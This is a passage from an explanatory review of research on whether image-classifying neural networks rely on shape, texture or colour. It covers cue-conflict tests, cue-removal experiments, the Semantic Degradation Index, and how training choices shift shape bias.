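| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | ImageNet labels | 2.8% | 2 |

The best models came close to the score of people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second and chose from nine icons. The SigLIP model solved more than three times as many pairs as the ordinary ViT-B/16, although their top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is almost the same (75.0% and 76.4%). The comparison isn't quite even, because SigLIP matched the pictures to written category names, while ViT-B/16 had to use ImageNet's 1,000 labels. That alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since DINOv2 also used ImageNet labels and solved 44 pairs.

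Scores also depended on how a transformer represents the position of each square of the picture. The standard ViT-B/16, which learns a separate code for each position, scored 23.6%, while versions that represent the squares' positions relative to one another scored between 38.9% and 52.8%.

Doshi and colleagues used BagNets to test whether a network could succeed by using the patterns that form where two squares meet, which differ between the two pictures. BagNets scored close to chance, so these local patterns are not enough. This result also addresses a small flaw in the design. The researchers trimmed each picture from 256 to 224 pixels before testing, which cut a strip from the outer squares, so the two pictures no longer contained exactly the same pixels. If these differences had been enough to solve the task, BagNets should have scored higher. The researchers also made a larger set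 of 1,440 pairs, and the 86 models' scores on it correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with their scores on the original set.

In another control, the researchers restricted one layer of DINOv2 at a time. DINOv2 divides a picture into small squares 14 pixels wide, and in the restricted layer each square could exchange information only with squares up to two places away. This lowered the score sharply in the middle layers, while blocking only the nearby squares hardly changed it. Two places is only 28 pixels, less than half the width of one of the puzzle's 16 squares. The middle layers must therefore relate pieces more than 28 pixels apart, but they may not need to relate opposite ends of the animal.

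The results weaken the claim that neural networks in general cannot use global shape. The 2018 finding was about AlexNet and VGG-19, and ResNet-50 still solves only a sixth of the pairs. The best transformers, however, could tell a wolf from an elephant by the arrangement of the squares, the only cue available. The results do not measure how much these models rely on arrangement in ordinary photographs, where fur and background are also available. All nine categories are animals in black paint, so the scores may not carry over to other objects or styles.

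### Masking the background of cue-conflict images

Doshi and colleagues also compared their score with shape bias. Three ways of raising a network's shape bias, including training it on photographs repainted in random styles, had little or no effect on the number of pairs it could solve. The two scores had a correlation of 0.64 across the 86 models, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

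To find out why shape bias can rise without better use of arrangement, they used cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background, as Tartaglini and colleagues had done with fewer models. They also changed the score to take account of how many shapes a network recognises:

$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t} \times \frac{n_s}{N}}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of shape and texture answers and $N$ is the number of images. The ResNet-50 with 180 shape answers and 628 texture answers out of 1,200 had an ordinary shape bias of 22.3%, and so did the imaginary network with only 45 and 157. The corrected score is 18% for the first and 9% for the second.

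Even with this correction, masking the background raised scores consistently and substantially across the 86 models. Masking gave ordinary networks about as large a gain as training them on repainted photographs and testing them on the original images. Masking changes the picture but not the network, so the network cannot have become better at recognising shapes. The gain from training could likewise come from relying less on texture, which would explain why that training helped so little on the anagrams.

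## Measuring reliance by removing one cue at a time

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a classifier follows when two cues conflict, but cues rarely conflict in ordinary photographs. A classifier's reliance on a cue is the accuracy it loses on ordinary photographs when an experimenter removes that cue and leaves the others in place. Burgert and colleagues measured reliance this way in 2025 and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. In July 2026 Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of test and reached the opposite conclusion.

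### Why preference and reliance can differ

Suppose a classifier always goes by shape when shape and texture conflict, so it labels a cat with elephant skin "cat". In 60 of 100 ordinary cat photographs, both the outline and the fur are clear. In another 30, the cat is curled up or half hidden by a cushion, and only the fur identifies it. The last 10 are too dark to show the fur, and only the outline identifies the cat. The classifier gets 70 photographs right without the fur and 90 without the outline, so it relies more on texture even though it prefers shape.

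*Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP with a large transformer had a shape bias of 59.2% on cue-conflict images, meaning it chose the shape label more often than the texture label. Its accuracy was 97.6% on ordinary images, 94.0% on scrambled images and 84.5% on images with the texture smoothed away. Yet removing texture lowered its accuracy by 13.1 points, compared with only 3.6 for scrambling.

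A classifier may use a cue and still lose no accuracy when that cue is removed, because another cue is enough. The same can happen when a classifier still labels a scrambled image correctly. Removing two cues together can reveal this overlap.

### The experiment of Burgert and colleagues

Burgert and colleagues selected 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. They then made four altered versions of each photograph:

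| Cue to remove | Operation |
|---|---|
| Global shape | Shuffling a 3 by 3 grid of squares, each about 75 pixels wide |
| Local shape | Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid of squares, each about 37 pixels wide |
| Texture | Bilateral filtering, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, so that fur becomes smooth but strong edges stay sharp |
| Colour | Converting the picture to greyscale |

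Twenty people took part. Each person saw every photograph once, in one of the five versions, for a fifth of a second, and then clicked on one of 16 written category names or on a "not clear" button. The networks classified the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than 50% of the probability.

The researchers report relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. A network that is right on 95% of the originals and 76% of the altered versions has kept 80% of its accuracy. Some of the results were:

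| Who classified the pictures | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture filtered | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, longer and more varied training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet, a convolutional network | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
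| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% after the fine shuffle, which leaves the texture in place. A network that relied mainly on texture should have shown the reverse pattern. Burgert and colleagues therefore argue that networks like ResNet-50 rely on local shape, and that this may explain why they gave cue-conflict images the texture's label. People also lost the most accuracy from the fine shuffle, though far less than ResNet-50 did.

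The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the gap between 28% and 62% must come from their training. The longer training included pictures with rectangles erased or replaced by pieces of other pictures. These have some of the same false edges as a shuffled picture, so the second network may have kept more accuracy partly because it had been trained on pictures with such edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of similarity between training and test pictures could affect their results for pretrained networks.

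When measured separately, ImageNet's 1,000 categories kept an average of 24% of their accuracy after the fine shuffle and 62% after filtering. The shuffle reduced accuracy more than filtering did in 88% of the categories. The exceptions included zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall, which all have a distinctive surface.

Two checks deal with possible flaws in the method. When the researchers dropped the 50% rule and counted the network's first choice, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 36% after the fine shuffle instead of 28%, and the order of the results stayed the same. The other check concerned the false edges that shuffling creates. The researchers copied the thin strips on either side of each cut from a shuffled picture onto the intact one, which produced the grid lines without moving the squares:

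| Grid | ResNet-50, lines only | ResNet-50, full shuffle | ConvNeXt V2, lines only | ConvNeXt V2, full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 95.0% | 92.1% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 4 by 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| 8 by 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the lines alone don't explain the loss. But for the ordinary ResNet-50 on the finest grid, the lines alone caused a 46-point loss, compared with 93 points for the full shuffle. Not all of that 46-point loss is an artefact, because the lines also interrupt some real contours. Still, a good part of the measured reliance on local shape may be a reaction to the grid lines.

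### Medical and satellite pictures

Burgert and colleagues then applied the same operations to three types of picture, with five datasets for each: ordinary photographs, medical images and pictures of the ground from above. They used a ResNet-50 throughout. The datasets have different numbers of categories, so the researchers adjusted relative accuracy for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

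With eight categories, for example, guessing gives 12.5% accuracy. A network whose accuracy falls from 92.5% to 52.5% has lost 40 of the 80 percentage points it had above chance, so its relative accuracy is 50%.

On ordinary photographs, shuffling reduced performance the most, while filtering and greyscale had little effect. Greyscale caused a substantial drop on most of the medical datasets, but not on chest X-rays, which were already grey. Colour often matters to diagnosis in pictures of skin and stained tissue. Filtering moderately reduced performance on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on retinas and skin.

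The satellite and aerial networks depended most on texture. Filtering lowered their accuracy substantially on all five datasets, and shuffling lowered it less than on ordinary photographs. Many categories are types of land, such as fields and residential areas, which have a typical surface but no typical outline. Removing colour also lowered accuracy notably.

The medical results are less certain because some of the networks were inaccurate even before any cue was removed. The retina network averaged only 44% across its categories, so it had little accuracy to lose. The skin network was right on 79% of all pictures but averaged only 54% across categories, which suggests that one or two common categories dominate the dataset. On such a dataset, a network can keep a high overall accuracy by naming the most common category, no matter which cue is removed.

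The medical and aerial networks had been trained only on medical or aerial pictures. When the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet, the aerial networks relied slightly more on shape and lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or colour was missing, but the general pattern remained. So what a network relies on depends on its pictures and categories, and a result from ImageNet doesn't show what a network trained for another purpose relies on.

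Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once from ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and near zero when only colour remained. This makes it less likely that the ranking came from redundancy between cues. However, the shape-only pictures were made with the same mild filter, which leaves some texture in the image.

### The objection that the operations are unequal

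A drop in accuracy depends on both how much the classifier relied on a cue and how much information the operation removed. If an experimenter removes half of a cat's fur texture in one test and nearly all of its outline in another, a classifier that relies equally on both cues will lose more accuracy in the second test. Jiang and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison between filtering and shuffling unreliable.

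The validation figures of Burgert and colleagues give the objection some support. They measured texture by how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the picture consists of fine detail. They measured shape by comparing the edges of the altered picture with those of the original, position by position. The original scores 1 on both measures:

| Operation | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
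|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Fine shuffle (6 by 6) | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Filtering left about half of the texture measure, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape measure. Kim and colleagues also object that the experiment does not fully account for low-level texture, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their filter does not remove all of it.

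But the two measures are on different scales, so you can't tell from 0.52 and 0.18 how unequal the operations are. Jiang and colleagues demonstrate this by moving a picture five pixels sideways. This greatly lowers the shape measure because the edges no longer line up with the original, yet the object is as recognisable as before. A shuffle moves almost every edge, so it would score low even if every square contained a recognisable part.

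### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues wanted a single scale for the damage done by any operation, so they measured how well the 16 categories remain separated after it. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) takes five steps:

1. They describe each intact picture by a long list of numbers. A program divides the picture into 21 regions of three sizes and measures how much detail of each size and direction each region contains, separately for red, green and blue. No neural network is involved.
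2. They use the intact pictures to find a small set of combinations of these numbers, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories. Each picture becomes a point in this space.
3. They compute the separability of the intact pictures, called $J$, by dividing the scatter between categories by the scatter within categories.
4. They put the altered pictures through the same calculation, with the combinations from the second step unchanged, and compute $J$ again.
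5. They compare the two values.

In symbols,

$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2} \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $z_i$ is the point for picture $i$, $\mu_k$ is the average point of category $k$, $n_k$ is the number of pictures in it, and $\mu$ is the average of all the points. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant below the line to avoid dividing by zero.) An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as well separated as before, and an SDI near 1 means that they have almost merged.

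In an invented example, two pictures of cats and two of trucks are each represented by a single number. The intact cats are at 1 and 3, and the intact trucks are at 7 and 9. The cats average 2, the trucks average 8, and all four pictures average 5. Each category average is 3 away from 5, so the scatter between categories is $2 \times 3^2 + 2 \times 3^2 = 36$. Each picture is 1 away from its category's average, so the scatter within categories is 4, and $J$ is 36/4 = 9.

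| Version | Cats | Trucks | Scatter between | Scatter within | $J$ | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 36 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Blurred | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Strongly distorted | 1, 5 | 5, 9 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0.89 |

Suppose a network keeps 60% of its accuracy on the blurred pictures and 50% on the distorted ones. This doesn't show that it relies more on shape, because the distortion did more damage to the categories. If the experimenter weakens the distortion until its SDI is also 0.56 and the network then keeps 75% of its accuracy, the blur reduces accuracy more at equal damage, which suggests that the network relies more on texture.

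Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 pictures using Burgert and colleagues' procedure. They removed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour, and disturbed shape with grid distortion, their smooth substitute for shuffling. They applied each operation at many strengths and compared the networks' accuracy where the two had similar SDI values.

All five convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, Inception v3 and MobileNetV4) kept less accuracy after blur than after distortion at similar SDI. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these two operations.

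Jiang and colleagues also tested five transformers. These generally kept more accuracy than the convolutional networks under both operations, and their advantage was clearest at high SDI. Jiang and colleagues found the same difference using brain recordings from eight people who had looked at natural scenes. They fitted models that predict activity in the visual cortex from a network's internal values for the intact pictures, then gave these models the network's values for blurred or distorted versions. The predictions got worse for both types of network, but less so for transformers.

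### Problems with the reply

Jiang and colleagues made two changes at once. They matched the operations by SDI, but they also replaced both of the main operations that Burgert and colleagues had used. Their pilot study, which used one fixed strength of each operation without matching, helps to separate the effects:

| Network | Accuracy kept after blur | Accuracy kept after distortion |
|---|---|---|
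| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| Inception v3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Four of the five networks lost more from blur even before matching, so the new operations seem to account for much of the reversal. Computing the SDI of the original filter and shuffle would show how much matching contributes by itself, but Jiang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include those two operations.

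The change from shuffling to distortion probably matters most. A ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after the fine shuffle in one experiment and 72% after distortion in the other, even though distortion left less of the shape measure (about 0.12, compared with 0.18 for shuffling). This supports Jiang and colleagues' point that the measure is a poor guide to damage, but the two operations also removed different things, since distortion keeps neighbouring parts together and adds no grid lines.

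The SDI also depends on the hand-made numbers in its first step, which describe how much detail each region contains. That is only part of what a network or a person can use. If a blur removes a cue that these numbers barely reflect, the SDI will be too low and the network will seem to rely on texture more than it does. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other formulas for the distance between categories, but this tests the formula more than the hand-made numbers.

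The SDI also does not measure distribution shift. If blurring moved all four pictures in the example up by 10, to 11, 13, 17 and 19, the distances between them would stay the same, so the SDI would be 0. A network trained on sharp photographs could still fail on the blurred ones because it had never learned from anything like them, and its loss of accuracy would then count as reliance on texture. Similar SDI values mean that similar amounts of category information remain by this measure, but the pictures may not be equally unfamiliar to the network.

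Finally, the researchers scored the same 800 pictures they had used to find the best combinations of numbers. They kept up to 512 numbers per picture for this search, and with that many, some combinations would separate these particular pictures by chance. This would inflate $J$ for the intact pictures, so even a harmless alteration could lower it. Finding the combinations on one set of pictures and scoring another would remove the problem.

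### Cue decomposition

In 2025, Heinert and colleagues used a third pair of operations to split each picture into one version with mainly shape and another with mainly texture. Unlike style transfer, neither operation needs a neural network.

To keep the shape, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour rather like heat through a metal plate, except that the colour moves easily along an edge but hardly at all across it. After 16,384 small steps, a cat's fur has blended into smooth patches while the outline remains.

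To keep the texture, they used Voronoi shuffling. A program picks 32 random points in the picture and assigns every pixel to the nearest point, which divides the picture into 32 irregular polygons. It then fills each polygon with a piece of the same shape copied from a random place in the original, so some parts of the cat may appear twice and others not at all. The polygons average about 1,570 pixels, close to the roughly 1,400 pixels of each square in Burgert and colleagues' fine shuffle.

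The researchers tested 43 pretrained networks on 1,200 pictures from the usual 16 categories. Some of the results were:

| Network | Original pictures | After diffusion | After Voronoi shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.3% | 22.8% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 24.3% | 84.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.4% | 69.9% | 93.1% |
| EVA-02, a large transformer | 99.7% | 92.1% | 98.8% |

ResNet-50 did far worse without texture than after shuffling, the reverse of Burgert and colleagues' result. Diffusion probably changes images much more than their bilateral filter, after which ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. But the shuffled pieces are about the same size in both experiments, so something else must explain why the shuffling results differ (84% here, 28% in theirs).

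Heinert and colleagues found that accuracy can depend heavily on how the image is shuffled. Their ResNet-50 scored 76.3% when they shuffled an 8 by 8 grid of squares, but 6.6% when they turned the grid by 45 degrees, which gave diamonds of comparable size. Both shuffles destroy the outline and leave the texture, so the shape of the pieces or the direction of the cuts must have made the difference. A test with only the diamonds would have suggested that ResNet-50 depends almost completely on shape.

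The results also differ for what appears to be the same operation, the 8 by 8 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 kept 7% of its accuracy and the better-trained one kept 34%, compared with 76.3% here. The teams used different pictures, and probably different training and scoring. The 50% rule explains little of the gap, since dropping it raised the fine-shuffle result by only eight or nine points.

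Heinert and colleagues combine the two accuracies into a score. If $Q_S$ is a network's accuracy on the diffused pictures and $Q_T$ its accuracy on the shuffled ones, then

$$S = \frac{Q_S / s}{Q_S / s + Q_T / t}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the average accuracies of all the tested networks on the two sets. They treat a score above 0.5 as a bias towards shape. The average on the shuffled pictures was 85.4%, and the published scores imply an average of about 57% on the diffused ones. For the CLIP transformer that prefers shape, the calculation is

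$$\frac{0.845 / 0.57}{0.845 / 0.57 + 0.940 / 0.854} \approx 0.57$$

This network therefore counts as biased towards shape, even though it lost more accuracy without texture than without shape. Because the score is relative to the group's averages, it shows that the network does better without texture than most others, and a different group would give it a different score. The two accuracies show its reliance on each cue more clearly.

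The score ranks networks in much the same order as the cue-conflict shape bias (a rank correlation of 0.91). The correlation is weaker support for the score than it would otherwise be, because Heinert and colleagues compared several ways of extracting texture and gave agreement with the cue-conflict score as one reason for preferring Voronoi shuffling. The correlation was 0.27 with square patches and −0.30 with diamonds.

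A network's two accuracies, each measured with one cue removed, can be averaged and divided by its accuracy on the original images. For ResNet-50 this ratio is $(0.243 + 0.843) / (2 \times 0.990)$, or 0.55. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.95 with accuracy under noise, blur, contrast changes and other corruptions, compared with 0.79 for the cue-conflict shape bias. Some of this correlation is expected because blur, like diffusion, removes fine texture. But it suggests that how much accuracy a network loses when either cue is removed is more useful to know than which cue it prefers.

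The method's results also vary with the type of picture, as Burgert and colleagues found. Heinert and colleagues tested programs that label every pixel of a scene, scoring them by how much their labelled regions overlapped the true ones. On street scenes, the score of the convolutional design DeepLabV3+ fell from 0.80 to 0.18 after diffusion and to 0.35 after shuffling. On a varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, its score fell from 0.45 to 0.20 after diffusion and to 0.11 after shuffling. It relied more on texture in the street scenes and more on shape in the varied ones, though the two collections also have very different numbers of categories.

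### What both sides could accept

Jiang and colleagues say that their finding and Burgert and colleagues' both depend on the operations used, and both teams accept that no operation isolates a cue perfectly. A claim such as "ResNet-50 relies on texture" is therefore incomplete without the operation and its strength. With the operations described here, the same network architecture kept between 7% and 84% of its accuracy when researchers scrambled images into pieces of roughly similar size.

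Comparing classifiers under the same operation is much safer. People kept 76% of their accuracy after the fine shuffle, while the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 28%. The shuffle removed the same information for both, so the inequality between shuffling and filtering does not affect this result. The false edges may still have lowered the network's accuracy more than people's, which would be a real difference between them but not necessarily one in their use of shape.

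Both teams also found that colour matters least for ordinary photographs. Converting images to greyscale caused the smallest loss for all ten networks Jiang and colleagues tested, and for most of those Burgert and colleagues tested. Neither result extends to medical or aerial pictures.

The teams still disagree about whether convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on shape or on texture. Jiang and colleagues are right that unequal operations can't settle this, but no one has shown that their index makes the operations equal. A convincing answer would have to hold across several ways of removing each cue, but the square and diamond shuffles led to opposite conclusions about the same ResNet-50.

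## Why a classifier comes to use one cue more than another

Two networks with the same architecture can respond very differently to the same test, as the two ResNet-50s did after the fine shuffle. To find out why, researchers keep the test the same and change one thing about how they make the network. They have changed the training pictures, the augmentation (random alterations to those pictures during training), the architecture and the training objective (the task that training rewards).

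### Training on repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks rely on texture because it works well for classifying ImageNet images. They tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. This makes texture almost no help in predicting the label but leaves the outlines mostly intact.

The styles came from a collection of 79,434 paintings. The method that made the cue-conflict images would have taken far too long on more than a million photographs, so the researchers used a faster one called AdaIN. It runs the photograph and the painting through a network, then gives each channel of the photograph the average and spread of the same channel in the painting:

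$$x' = \sigma_p \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu_p$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's average and standard deviation for the photograph, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are those for the painting. Suppose a channel has the values 1 and 3 at two positions in the photograph, so its average is 2 and its standard deviation 1. If the painting's figures are 10 and 4, the new values are 6 and 14. The second position still has the higher value, so the pattern stays where it was. Using a different method from the one behind the test images also made it less likely that the network would do well just by getting used to the marks that one method leaves.

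A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures of Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. Small patches were also much less useful on these pictures. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet, while ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% to 79.0%. A BagNet with squares of 33 by 33 pixels still reached 48.9% on Stylized-ImageNet, so repainting leaves a good deal of local information, perhaps including the shapes of ears and wheels.

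Geirhos and colleagues then compared four ways of training a ResNet-50. They tested each network on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on object detection, which means finding each object in an image and drawing a box around it.

| Training pictures | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Object detection score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 |
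| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.72% | 75.1 |

The paper links the better detection to shape, since a box around an object follows its overall form. But the network with the 81% shape bias, in the second row, was no better at detection than the ordinary one and much worse at classifying photographs. Only the networks trained on both sets of images showed gains. The network in the last row also had more training than the one in the first, which could account for its extra 0.59 points on ImageNet.

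### Learning shape is not harder

Training on Stylized-ImageNet shows that a convolutional network can learn to follow shape, but texture might still be easier to learn. Hermann and colleagues tested this with Navon figures, which psychologists use to study how people see wholes and details. Each is a large letter built from small copies of another, such as a big H made of little S's. The large letter stands for shape and the small ones for texture. Because both come from the same alphabet, they differ only in size.

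The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name the large letter in one experiment and the small letters in another, using between 5% and 100% of the training pictures. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer pictures and less training to do it. The networks also learned the shape labels of cue-conflict images, but the researchers warn against comparing shape and texture there because nobody knows how much of each cue style transfer preserves.

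Researchers have concluded that the preference for texture comes from training on ImageNet and not from a built-in difficulty with shape. One possible reason is that ImageNet's categories include 120 dog breeds, and a network needs to use the texture of fur to tell them apart.

### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

Another reason is cropping. In standard training, the network sees a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. A piece of the cat photograph that small may show only striped fur, but the label is still "tabby cat". When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, the shape bias of all four networks they tried rose. ResNet-50's rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

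They then added changes one at a time, so each row of this table includes all the changes above it:

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
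| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + alterations to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last two networks gave more shape answers than texture answers, although neither was trained on repainted pictures. Shape answers more than tripled, so the shape bias did not rise only because the networks recognised texture less often. Accuracy on sketches did not rise in proportion to the shape bias. Colour distortion alone produced 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained in accuracy, and the last three changes together added less than a point while the shape bias rose from 36% to 62%.

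The training pictures matter in other ways too. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) reports that networks that label each pixel in near-infrared pictures from cars relied more on texture when trained only on computer-generated pictures. Restyling the pictures moved the networks towards shape, by an amount that depended on the architecture. Training on more pictures does not necessarily increase reliance on shape. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) report in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional pictures had the same 21% shape bias as the standard one.

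### Architecture and training objective

Hermann and colleagues compared 16 convolutional architectures trained with the same settings, and all of them followed texture more often than shape. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and replacing its convolutions with attention, the mechanism that transformers use, lowered this to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the visual system of primates scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%.

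To compare training objectives, the researchers trained networks on tasks that need no labels, then froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to predict ImageNet labels. One task was to tell how far a picture had been rotated. Another, SimCLR, was to produce similar internal values for two altered versions of the same picture.

| Objective for ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
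|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| Rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% |
| ImageNet labels, with SimCLR's augmentation | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% |

The rotation task raised the shape-bias score almost entirely by reducing texture answers. SimCLR looks better, but training on ordinary labels with the same augmentation did better still, so SimCLR's augmentation probably mattered more than its objective. This comparison is the main evidence for Hermann and colleagues' claim that augmentation matters more than architecture or objective.

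The claim applies to the convolutional networks and training objectives of 2020. Other objectives can have large effects. Adversarial training, for example, raises shape bias, as *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also found. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training of a vision network, though this result is on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

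### Shape information that the answers do not use

A network that answers "elephant" to a cat with elephant skin may still hold information about the cat's shape. Researchers can look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the values inside a network whose own weights stay fixed. If $h$ is the list of values in one layer, the probe's score for category $k$ is

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

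where training sets only the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$. The probe can do no more than add up the layer's values with different weights. If it names the shape correctly in new pictures, the layer must already hold the shape in a form that a weighted sum can read.

A network may classify an image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "elephant" only because the skin outweighs the outline. In that case, a probe trained on shape labels learns to give the skin no weight and classifies the image as "cat" from the same activations.

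Hermann and colleagues trained one probe to name the shape in cue-conflict images and another to name the texture. With 16 categories, guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Layer | Shape probe | Texture probe | The network's own shape answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-50, last convolutional layer | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% |

Both networks hold far more information about shape than their classifications suggest. The comparison with the last column is uneven, because the probes were trained on cue-conflict images to ignore texture, while the networks were trained only on ordinary photographs. The probes also do not show that the information is about global shape, since the contours of two ears might be enough for a probe to succeed.

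Shape became harder to decode with a probe in later layers. In ResNet-50, the drop came at the step that averages each channel over the whole image, which discards the location of each pattern. Part of the drop may occur because a probe has far fewer values to work with after averaging.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found more evidence that networks give shape little weight. They took a ResNet-18 trained on photographs from 20 ImageNet categories, froze its filters, and trained only its normalization layers on repainted photographs. These layers multiply each channel by one number and add another. On 400 cue-conflict images, the network's shape answers rose from 63 to 130. Because the filters had not changed, the increase must have come from reweighting patterns the network could already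 detect.

### Training on an infant's view

Lu and colleagues made networks rely more on shape by training them on pictures that imitate how human sight develops. They combined decades of measurements into curves for sharpness, contrast and colour from birth to age 25, and degraded the training pictures to match. In the middle version of this "developmental visual diet", each pass through the training pictures represented two months of life.

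For contrast, the program describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes, and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\ 1)}$$

Here $t$ is the age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are settings. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and $C_t = 0$ at birth, the program deletes any wave weaker than one ten-thousandth of the strongest. If $C_t$ is 0.9 at 200 months and $\lambda$ is 100, the threshold is 20 times lower than at birth. Lu and colleagues found that strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry texture.

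The middle version had a shape bias of 83% and was about four points less accurate on photographs than an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers also trained networks with only some of the changes. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 41%, compared with 34% for ordinary training. Blur with colour gave 44%, contrast alone 73%, and all three together 85%. Each figure comes from a single network, but contrast raised shape bias far more than blur, the focus of earlier studies.

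A network trained on the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order gave fewer shape answers than one trained on the chronological schedule. This suggests that the schedule has an effect that ordinary augmentation does not.

In another test, the parts of a scene form a hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of the shapes, and one trained on repainted photographs identified 14.3%, despite its high shape bias. The developmental version tuned most strongly for shape identified 36.2%, but the version that matched the ordinary network's accuracy on photographs identified only 16.4%. Most of the gain on hidden shapes therefore came with lower accuracy on photographs.

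### Does shape bias make a network more robust?

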